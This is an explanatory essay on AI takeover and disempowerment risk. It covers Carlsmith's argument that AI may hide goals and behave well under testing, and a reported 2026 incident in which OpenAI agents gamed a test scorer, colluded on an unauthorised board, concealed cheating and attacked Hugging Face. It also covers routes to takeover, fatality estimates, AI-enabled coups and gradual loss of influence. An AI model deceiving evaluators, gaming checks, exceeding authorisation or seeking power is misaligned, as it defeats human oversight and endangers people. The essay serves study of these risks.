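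This makes power useful to an AI system, but the system would still have to expect that an attempt to seize it would succeed and that the gains would outweigh the losses. Very few people try to take over the world, because they would almost certainly fail, most of them care about others, and their various motives hold each other back. AI systems might have equally mixed motives, but those motives wouldn't have to include any concern for people. Training that rewards a single measurable result could also produce a system more single-minded than a human.

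An AI system that understood its situation would know that reaching for power too early would probably fail, so it would have reason to behave well in every test and wait. Training against deception might not help, because punishing a system for the lies that people detect may teach it only to avoid detectable lies. Carlsmith describes a similar problem that the computer scientist Charles Ofria met while studying the evolution of simulated organisms. Ofria wanted to stop them from multiplying too quickly, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves while it lasted. When he varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to behave unpredictably, and some got through each time. Selection for passing the test produced this behaviour without any planning by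 the organisms.

Finally, the system's attempt to take power has to succeed. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take over the world. An AI system might work towards one by copying itself, breaking into other computers, earning or stealing money, persuading people to help, and taking control of automated factories or weapons. Carlsmith finds limits to most of these methods. The usefulness of hacking depends on the defences of the time. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, new technology can require laboratories and physical experiments, and the defenders would have AI of their own.

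He doesn't think one system would have to win outright. Many competing AI systems could still leave humans without power, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines this last step separately, assuming that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asking whether people would then lose theirs. That would not follow automatically. A rich company has a lot of power, but its competitors and customers still have some. AI systems would need a far greater lead to leave everyone else with none.

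### Where the suddenness comes from

Most of Carlsmith's claims are compatible with a slow loss of control. The fifth, that scattered attempts to gain power add up to the disempowerment of nearly everyone, describes a sudden catastrophe only if this happens faster than people can respond, which Carlsmith doesn't assume.

Much of the disagreement is about take-off, the passage from AI somewhat beyond today's to AI that is far more capable and dangerous. Carlsmith distinguishes several ideas about take-off that people often conflate. It can be fast in calendar time, discontinuous (faster than past trends would suggest), or concentrated, with one group or system far ahead of all the others. It can also be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI, which speeds up research again. In the narrowest version, a single system repeatedly improves itself.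 Take-off need not have all these features. Progress could be very fast, for example, while still following earlier trends and leaving several companies about equally advanced.

Calendar time matters most to the claim that a catastrophe would be sudden. Suppose that after an alarming failure it takes two years to find out what went wrong, agree on new rules and enforce them. Society can do this five times if the dangerous stage of development lasts ten years, but not even once if it lasts six months. Rapid progress also disrupts other institutions and turns a lead of a few months into a much larger advantage over competitors.

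Even if AI progress is slow, people could also lose control suddenly if AI systems hide their goals. The systems might spend years gaining access and trust. People would notice nothing until the systems acted, and might lose control within days. Carlsmith adds that systems could keep behaving well long after deployment and change only when circumstances did, perhaps because other failures had thrown society into confusion. Methods for detecting hidden goals would be especially valuable in this case, because they could give people years of warning.

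### AI agents outside their authorisation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a test of their ability to exploit software weaknesses. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, although OpenAI had placed them in separate environments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face and obtained data from it. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

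These events support several steps of the takeover argument. The agents sought access that nobody had given them because it was useful for something else. Most often, they said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hundreds of them cooperated over several days. Many also tried to make their cheating look legitimate.

The evidence for a takeover attempt is much weaker. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports no plan to gain lasting control over people. He found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that most of their concealment was an attempt to get past the scorer. It is unclear how far they would have gone in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, the evaluation organisation METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover this question and whether particular training runs had reinforced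 the misbehaviour.

According to METR's report of the same title (2026), two METR staff and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent only six days in total at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security breach from the inquiry, so their findings can't show how close the incident came to something worse.

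There were signs before the July attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts in May and used them to probe the site, though researchers found no evidence that they broke in then. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, uncovered this activity only after the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Researchers have since linked its agents to activity on a disused German wiki and on RubyGems, a collection of software packages, and the company confirmed some of these incidents only after others had made them public.

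For people who fear a sudden takeover, the May incident is worrying because a warning came two months earlier and nobody used it. But the agents showed little of the patient concealment described in the takeover argument. They left traces in several places well before they could have resisted being shut down.

### Would smaller failures come first?

The incidents bear on an objection that the researcher Ben Garfinkel raised in 2020. He argued that if AI progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should see signs of the danger well before a catastrophe. They would then have time to work on solutions, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in frightening ways.

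Carlsmith agrees that early failures, which he calls warning shots, are likely, but he doubts that they would be enough. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some of their fixes may correct only the behaviour they noticed. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which actions people would catch, so failures might become rarer while the underlying problem stayed the same. Developers could easily mistake this for success. Some organisations might carry on even if they fully understood the risk. He compares this with climate change, a problem that is still growing even though a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s.

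Carlsmith also gives more encouraging precedents. Accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to build far fewer of them, and societies have largely refused to clone humans. A serious but limited AI disaster might lead to international rules that seem impossible now. The objection therefore works well against the idea that a takeover would come with no warning at all, but less well against the fear that the warnings will be ambiguous or come too late for slow institutions to act on them.

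### Can unreliable systems take over?

AI systems with remarkable abilities can still fail at simple tasks. A takeover would presumably involve many steps, and an error at any of them could expose it. If a plan has fifty steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, the plan succeeds only about 8% of the time.

This protection could disappear quickly. By the same arithmetic, the plan succeeds about 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. Systems can also check their work and try again, as long as nobody notices the first mistake. The July attack is a small example of how having many agents can make up for individual failures, since hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours.

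Carlsmith's account of deployment suggests a further reply. Companies have little use for AI systems that obviously don't work, so they have good reason to make them reliable before giving them important jobs. By the time these systems control much that matters, commercial pressure may have removed many of the errors that would have exposed them. But this reply assumes that a system reliable at ordinary work would also be reliable at carrying out a secret plan, which it could never practise openly and which its opponents would try to disrupt.

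### Does AI progress accelerate itself?

Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement may also need more research than the last. An intelligence explosion requires the first effect to outweigh the second. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes twelve months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the doublings keep getting shorter. Mathematically, infinitely many of them would fit into four years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

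The fact that AI helps to build AI doesn't settle the question, because it is true in both cases. Carlsmith insists that the claim of an explosion needs its own justification, since feedback loops can also peter out. Computing capacity is one possible limit, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time however clever the researcher is. He calls the plausibility of very rapid escalation a very open question. If each doubling takes longer than the last, a sudden takeover would depend mainly on AI systems hiding their intentions for many years while people kept testing them.

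## Whether a sudden loss of control has to be violent

A takeover is complete once people can no longer win back control, and that can happen before anyone has died. Some people might die in a violent attack during the seizure of power. Others might die years later, not necessarily through violence, because the winners use the land, energy and water that people live on.

### Why a takeover might kill people

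In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers how an AI takeover could cause deaths. One possibility is that an AI system seizing power might kill people to stop them from fighting back, since they could launch missiles, sabotage its factories or build a rival AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argues that a system only a little more capable than humanity as a whole would have good reason to release an engineered virus once it had enough robots. People would pose less of a threat to a system far beyond human abilities. Greenblatt likewise expects more deaths if the AI is weaker.

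Competition between AI systems adds to the danger, because one may choose a risky and bloody plan over waiting if another could take over first. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Another commenter worries that an AI system might start a nuclear war by faking human communications, since the war would harm people more than machines. Greenblatt replied that the initial exchange would probably kill fewer than a billion people, and that he saw no strong argument that a nuclear winter would kill far more.

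Human rivals could cause mass death without any AI system trying to take over. In the drone war that Critch and Tsimerman imagine, automation has made countries less dependent on trade, which removes one reason to stay at peace. Leaders then can't call off the automated attacks without looking weak, and the machines keep fighting even as the people on each side die out.

The largest danger in Greenblatt's account comes after the takeover. AI systems that held all the power might expand industry as fast as they could. This could boil the oceans or take the living world apart for energy and materials, killing everyone even if the systems had no hostility towards people.

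### Why it might leave them alive

Killing people can also make a takeover less likely to succeed. An attack alerts the survivors, drives away any human allies and may provoke a response that quiet preparation would have avoided. Greenblatt's example is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems gradually build up their power and kill people at the end, when doing so hardly affects their chances of success. Mass killing earlier would only have made their success less certain.

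He also finds human coups surprisingly bloodless. Several commenters reject the comparison because AI would need neither subjects nor customers. Human plotters usually want a living population to rule, and sanctions may stop a murderous regime from selling its country's minerals. This weakens the analogy but doesn't make it useless, because plotters also avoid bloodshed to encourage surrender. Soldiers and officials are more likely to give up if they expect to survive. An AI system that made resistance hopeless might also get people to surrender, and would then gain little by killing them.

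Even a system with no use for people might keep them alive if it gave up little enough by doing so. Greenblatt thinks that moving everybody into shelters would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month. A system planning to settle other galaxies would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It might accept that loss because training had left it with some slight concern for people, or because somebody else would reward it. The reward might come from an alien civilisation that it later met, or from beings that it could never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do in return. Philosophers call this second arrangement acausal trade.

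Powerful AI might also gain from trading with people. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the common argument that it would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, but people can't tell them what to do or what they would get in return, whereas people and AI systems can talk to each other. Being able to trade gives people some protection for as long as they can do some work more cheaply than machines, which may not be long.

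### Greenblatt's estimates

If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about 50% of people to die, averaged over the possible outcomes, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. A takeover here means that AI systems acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize practically all power, and extinction means that every human dies within 300 years because of it. He also counts people as dead if the AI alters them beyond recognition without their consent, or copies them into a computer against wishes they would still hold after reflection.

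| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
| AI that actively wants to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

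For industrial expansion, he gives an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. For example, the AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or several systems might be racing each other, and sparing people would make a system fall behind. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that AI has at least a slight motive and that it is enough to keep people alive. He then adjusts this figure slightly for the possibility that AI cares a lot about people or has no interest in rapid growth.

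The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. In the other three-quarters of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds about 26 percentage points, bringing the overall expected share of people who die to roughly half.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His result depends heavily on his 85% estimate that AI would care even a little. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog could not go above 10 to 15%. At 15%, the chance that a slight motive saves people falls from about 70% to 12%. In the LessWrong discussion, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic and put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at about 35%.

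Much of the criticism concerns whether an AI with only a slight motive to spare people would give up even a billionth of the reachable universe to do so, since that could be a whole galaxy. One commenter compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who therefore buys only peaches instead of spending 1% of the money on apples. Greenblatt answered that he means a willingness to give up a tiny fraction of whatever one has. He thinks people often show this, and doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Neither side can yet show whether AI systems would have this sort of concern and keep it as they became more capable.

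### Extinction as the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think extinction is far more likely. The central claim of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like the current ones. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they write that on the present course the technology will "with high probability" kill everybody.

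Like Carlsmith, they think an AI system could behave well in training and still have the wrong goals. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they expect its goals to be as different from human flourishing as the sweetener sucralose is from sugar. A superintelligence would then use the world's resources for its own ends, and Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people "tend to die as a side effect". His earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?* makes this argument about an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity.

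Greenblatt agrees with them that if such an AI held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, he would expect everyone to die. He disagrees with them about how likely it is to have a small reason to spare people. In a parable by Soares, a being that wants only titanium cubes would see humans as single-minded, because they would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never spare one for cubes. An AI system could likewise have varied and complicated tastes that left nothing for people.

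Readers can't directly compare the two forecasts, because Greenblatt assumes a takeover while Yudkowsky and Soares predict one. If the chance of a takeover were 40%, for instance, Greenblatt's figures would imply a 10% chance of extinction through a takeover. A review in Lawfare calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. None of these is about whether an AI that took over would let people live.

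### When a small group of people takes power

People could also use AI to seize control from everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Coup plotters normally need many helpers, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. With enough capable AI, a small group might need no human help.

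A related article, *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), describes the steps. The plotters need control of enough AI systems, which they might get in several ways. A head of state could have developers train military AI to obey him rather than the law. Leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into their AI, which later systems would carry into the government and armed forces. A company or country far ahead in hacking could disable military systems or turn them on their owners. The plotters would then use their AI to seize the government. A small force might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

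Such a coup relies on at least the threat of force, but Hadshar also describes routes that don't. A group with vastly better AI than anyone else might persuade others to hand over power. Or AI companies might come to pay most of a government's taxes, and officials would no longer have a financial reason to look after citizens whose work brought in little revenue.

Her main example is an invented American company, Apex AI, whose systems match human scientists at AI research in 2029. The government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council of nine, and Apex gets three of the seats. The council's AI advisers run on Apex technology and subtly favour the company. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing capacity behind American AI, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the attempt quickly fails. By 2035 the executives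 could seize the council but have no need to. Their rise takes six years, longer than a coup would, but it leaves the same few people in charge.

Seizing one government would not be an existential catastrophe. Hadshar points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so a group that carried out a successful coup may still be far from controlling the world. The result could be existential only if the group gained that control and locked in its rule. Past dictators depended on people who could desert, strike or rebel, and their regimes had to survive their deaths. Automated soldiers and officials could replace those people, and might keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after he died.

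A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them an excellent opportunity to pursue those goals.

### What changes if nobody uses force

A takeover that killed half of the world's population would kill about four billion people. Greenblatt nonetheless thinks that, on most worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% should make little difference to what anyone does, because humanity would lose its power and the future would probably be much worse either way. This argument is less convincing for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Such a person would also value defences against engineered viruses, which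 might save many lives even if they couldn't prevent a takeover.

The use of force also affects who can respond, and how. The United Nations Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, and governments have police and soldiers to use against armed plotters. A company that gains control through mergers, contracts and persuasive advice may not break any law. Regulators, courts and voters would have to stop it, and in the Apex story they get most of their information through systems that the company controls. Even mass death may not count as murder. Critch and Tsimerman cite the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which unplanned deaths that result from an intended murder also count as murder. If industrial growth starved everyone, there might be no intended murder for the doctrine to apply to.

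Killing is easier to notice than persuasion, but people may be wrong about what caused the deaths. They might mistake an engineered virus for a natural outbreak, or blame a foreign government for a missile launch that an AI system faked, and so fight the wrong enemy.

A low death toll in an AI takeover could be a sign that the loss of control is permanent. A system that spares its opponents probably does so because they can't threaten it. A weaker system would have more reason to kill people, but they would also have a better chance of defeating it. So survivors of a bloodless takeover may not have a better chance of recovery, even though they would still have their cities, skills and numbers.

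Violence is more useful as a secondary description of a catastrophe than as a primary category. The same AI system might kill millions of people or none, depending on how much resistance it expected. By Greenblatt's figures, the most likely cause of extinction is industrial growth after a successful takeover. The main ways to prevent a takeover are also the same whether or not it would be violent: detecting hidden goals and secret loyalties, and stopping any small group from commanding too many AI systems. Whether the attacker would use force matters more to the police, armies and health services that would have to protect people during the attempt.

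## The case that humans could lose influence gradually, without a takeover

People could gradually lose their influence by delegating more and more to AI. Unlike the takeovers described so far, this gradual disempowerment does not require an AI system or a group of people to try to gain power. Kulveit and colleagues set out the fullest version of this argument in 2025, but parts of it are more than twenty years old.

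### Bostrom's outsourcers

In 2002 Bostrom called the slow erosion of values by competition "evolution into oblivion". In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described one way it could happen. Uploaded minds begin to buy mental skills from specialised suppliers because this is cheaper than maintaining their own. They start with arithmetic, go on to language, and finally pay for modules that study their goals and run their lives. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking lose out, like the hobbyists in his earlier paper. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced economy with no conscious beings left to enjoy it.

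As in 2002, Bostrom did not present this as a prediction, but he gave further reasons to doubt that a free market would protect minds that enjoy life for its own sake. More powerful competitors might take their property by influencing legislation. The minds' own values might change over the generations. And people who wanted such minds to exist in the distant future might each leave the expense to others. He added that the losers might give up their unprofitable pursuits before anyone forced them to, because they expected to fall behind.

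### Christiano's slow and abrupt stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tells two stories about what could happen if people build advanced AI without solving the alignment problem.

The case for a gradual loss of influence rests on some goals being easier to measure than others. An election campaign can learn by trial and error which messages win votes. It can't learn in the same way whether its candidate would help create the kind of society voters want, because the answer comes too late and is too hard to measure. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so easily measured goals would increasingly crowd out the rest. Police forces would reduce reported crime, but eventually they would do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Investors would own increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers would mislead them into thinking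 their money was changing the world.

For a time people would notice these problems and correct the measures. As the economy became harder to understand, they would have to hand this work to AI as well, and judge the AI by another measure. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer, experts would have real reasons to disagree, and any country that slowed down would fall behind.

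In the abrupt story, some AI systems seek influence and, like those in Carlsmith's argument, behave well as long as doing so serves their interests. But once society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from a widespread failure, they would have less reason to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might make a few systems fail, and those failures would set off others. Humans could also lose control without any visible destruction, for example if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

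A gradual loss of human influence may end in a sudden takeover. Carl Shulman complained in the comments on LessWrong that readers were picturing a future with no robot armies. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after things went wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because it contained the last chances to prevent the outcome. Shulman doubted that this period could last. He thought that people would use AI to undo the damage if they still had fairly well-aligned systems. If they had lost the power to do so, he thought they would soon lose nearly everything else.

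Christiano later told AXRP (2021) that the damage might be irreversible because, once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, AIs that don't want the change reversed would be doing almost all the world's work. In the LessWrong discussion, though, he thought people would most likely align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Companies that need no people

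Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, drew attention to competition among companies that use AI. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

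In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. He calls this network a production web. The companies retire their workers on generous terms and sell people goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water or oxygen then gradually runs out.

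Critch retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or banks automating to keep up and countries relaxing their rules to attract business. Every version ends the same way, so he doubts that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company would prevent that outcome. In his fastest version, people lose control in the second year, which leaves them little more time to respond than some takeovers would.

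Competition explains why companies would stop employing people, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would stop serving their customers and owners. In Critch's story, they stop partly because training has given their software goals that nobody fully understands. Kulveit and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which starts from why institutions serve people at all.

### Votes, purchases and being needed

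Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit influence. People use explicit influence when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose products that fit their values. They have implicit influence because institutions can't work without their labour and thought. A government that wants steel needs steelworkers, who must be healthy enough to work and willing to turn up. This gives even a dictator some reason to look after the population. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

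Their argument consists of six claims, and some have much better support than others. The assessments in the right-hand column are not theirs.

| Claim | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| 1. The economy, the state and similar systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. | Observation, and historical cases in which they served people very badly |
| 2. People keep these systems responsive partly by deliberate choices and partly because the systems need them. | Argument, with support from the history of states |
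| 3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken. | Argument from incentives, and analogy with oil states |
| 4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will produce those results more efficiently. | Argument, with present-day examples such as addictive online content |
| 5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. | Historical examples, such as tobacco companies' influence on law and public opinion |
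| 6. Together these changes would probably leave people unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to stay alive. | Conjecture |

None of the six requires an AI system to disobey the people responsible for it, but Tom Davidson questions whether people with aligned AI would lose their influence.

### The economy

According to figures Kulveit and colleagues collected in late 2024, about 60% of the United States' GDP pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. These figures are linked because most people earn their income by working, and companies produce what people will spend it on. Farmers, shippers and baristas can supply a stranger with coffee out of self-interest, because the stranger also does work that others will pay for.

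AI could interrupt this circulation by replacing workers, who would then have less to spend. It could also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. With a calculator, for example, people still had to decide what to calculate. If AI can make that kind of decision too, people may have nothing more complex to move to. The claim that AI will become this capable in nearly all jobs is a forecast, and past automation is evidence against it only to the extent that AI resembles earlier machines.

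Companies might keep replacing people even if they regretted it. AI can work without rest, and a company can copy a trained system cheaply, while each human expert takes years to train. Human labour is also subject to income tax, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which apply to AI. A company that insisted on human checks might be too slow to compete. People who expect a machine to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which increases the machine's advantage.

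Workers might see little warning in their pay. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

People would not automatically lose their influence as consumers if labour's share of income fell, since they could still spend money from investments or state payments. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership would protect them. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. By his own account, though, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, so the comparison is better evidence that people would lose relative position than that they would lose everything.

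### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They compare its development to evolution, with ideas competing to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it. A recipe, a currency or a good way of settling disputes helps the community that adopts it, and so tends to spread. An idea that ruins its followers eventually has no one left to pass it on. Harmful ideologies have still lasted a long time, but this dependence on people has limited how much harm they could do and still survive.

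AI systems might come to create most culture, choose what people see and produce a growing share of their material for one another. Ideas could then spread because machines process them easily. An early example of a cultural pattern passing from one AI system to another is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Users could then produce a similar personality in other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, with a few lines of prompting. But people did much to spread this pattern, because they found Sydney fascinating.

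AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies have spent decades learning to deal with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. With AI, a propagandist could test far more messages and find the most effective ones before people had learned to resist them.

Human culture might flourish even as it lost importance. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and a wider audience than before, although their cultures are marginal within modern states. A worse outcome, in which machines keep alive ideologies that would otherwise have died with their human followers, has no historical precedent. People would also find it hard to judge how far culture had come to conflict with their wishes, because culture shapes those wishes. For example, someone who grew up with AI companions might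 sincerely prefer them to people.

### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight, staff offices and obey most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make states more responsive. Rulers who wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Duvenaud similarly says that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get.

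AI could provide much of what governments now get from citizens. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse an order because it harmed their neighbours, and automated surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grew. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, people might need AI to understand their own rights. Governments would have strong reasons to accept these changes, because their rivals would be doing the same and AI officials could work faster than human ones without taking bribes or building up power of their own.

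The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Because citizens pay little tax, they take less part in politics. The government can also use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by AI profits to become similarly unresponsive to its citizens.

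The comparison with oil states could overstate or understate the risk. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so new revenue doesn't necessarily destroy working institutions. Norway is an unclear counterexample, though, because it has also kept taxing its citizens heavily. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials, and a state that had automated those jobs would depend on its population less than any oil state does.

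### A state that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country illustrates how citizens could lose bargaining power while their living standards rise. At each stage of automation, the government considers cutting its spending on citizens by a quarter. If it does, half of all workers will strike for a year, costing the government half of its tax revenue from work. All amounts are percentages of the first year's revenue.

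| Stage | Tax from work | Tax from AI profits | Spending on citizens | Saved by the cut | Lost to the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 90 | 10 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| AI in most offices | 80 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| AI does most work | 40 | 260 | 160 | 40 | 20 |
| Almost no human jobs | 4 | 996 | 400 | 100 | 2 |

With little automation, the cut would cost the government three times as much as it saved. The true cost would be higher, because the strike would also close companies and reduce the taxes they pay. If AI ran most offices, some business would continue during the strike, but the government would still lose twice what it saved.

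Once AI does most of the work, the government comes out 20 units ahead even after the strike. Citizens can still vote, protest and go to court, but they can no longer make the cut unprofitable by refusing to work. When almost no human jobs are left, citizens receive nearly seven times as much as they did at the start, but striking does almost nothing to protect that amount.

The example covers only implicit influence. An elected government that made the cut might well lose the next election, so the argument also needs an explanation of why voting would become less effective. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant, until elections changed little. A government would also have less to lose by restricting civil liberties. Duvenaud goes further. He thinks that if 30 or 40% of people had no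 job and plenty of time to protest, a state that let them protest as freely as today would collapse. People who lived on a fixed public budget would also have reason to silence one another, because any group that argued successfully for more would leave less for the rest. These are conjectures about conditions that no democracy has experienced.

### How a loss in one system spreads to the others

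Governments might protect workers from the market, and voters might protect the state from companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can do harm. A tax law can help workers or their employers, and a newspaper can expose a lobbyist or work for one. A hypothetical case in the freight industry shows how the connections could form a loop:

1. Freight companies replace drivers and dispatchers with AI, and their profits rise.
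2. They spend part of the profits on advertising and buy shares in media companies. More people come to think of human drivers as slow and dangerous.
3. Politicians now meet less resistance from voters and receive donations from the industry. They repeal the rule that every lorry must have a driver.
4. Automated freight becomes cheaper, and companies in other industries follow the example.
5. Former drivers have less money for unions and campaigns, so the next change in the law meets weaker opposition.

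Each link has happened before. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. But that history also includes the later campaigns, taxes and smoking bans that reduced its influence, and the loop above leaves out such negative feedback, for example a backlash from voters who had lost their jobs. (Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related hypothesis concerns interacting harms that end in collapse, whereas in this loop the economy may work well throughout.)

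Even a successful fix can create a new weakness. Suppose the government taxes the freight companies and pays every former driver a good income. The drivers are no longer poor, but they now depend on the government for their income, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Similarly, if people relied on the state to control harmful AI-generated culture, the state would gain more power over what they saw and believed. A country could refuse to take part in the process, but it might then fall behind its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues state on their website that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

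### From comfort to extinction

Everything up to this point is compatible with relative disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks that condition could last a long time, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. In his account, the danger of absolute disempowerment comes later, when that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce and some people can no longer afford what they need.

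Suppose a family spends 5% of its income on food. Its income grows by 3% a year, but the price of food grows by 6% because AI companies are bidding for the same land and energy. After about 104 years, food takes up the family's entire income, even though that income is more than twenty times what it was at the start.

People could lose the means to live without anyone attacking them. The owners of a data centre might offer more for a field than any farmer can, so the farmer sells and food becomes slightly more expensive. Manufacturers might stop making medicines and water pipes for customers who can't pay. If this continued everywhere until the last people could not afford to live, humanity would die out even though every sale was legal.

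A government could prevent this by reserving some land for people, so extinction also requires that governments have stopped responding to human needs. Duvenaud suggests that officials, or the AI systems that advise them, could come to regard using an acre to feed a few humans as a criminal waste if the same acre could support millions of virtual beings whom they considered more deserving.

This is the most speculative part of the case, because it requires every form of protection to fail, including property rights, public payments and even a small reserve. Greenblatt's point that a powerful AI would give up very little by keeping people alive also applies here. Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that doing so might take very few resources, and that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small rent for ever.

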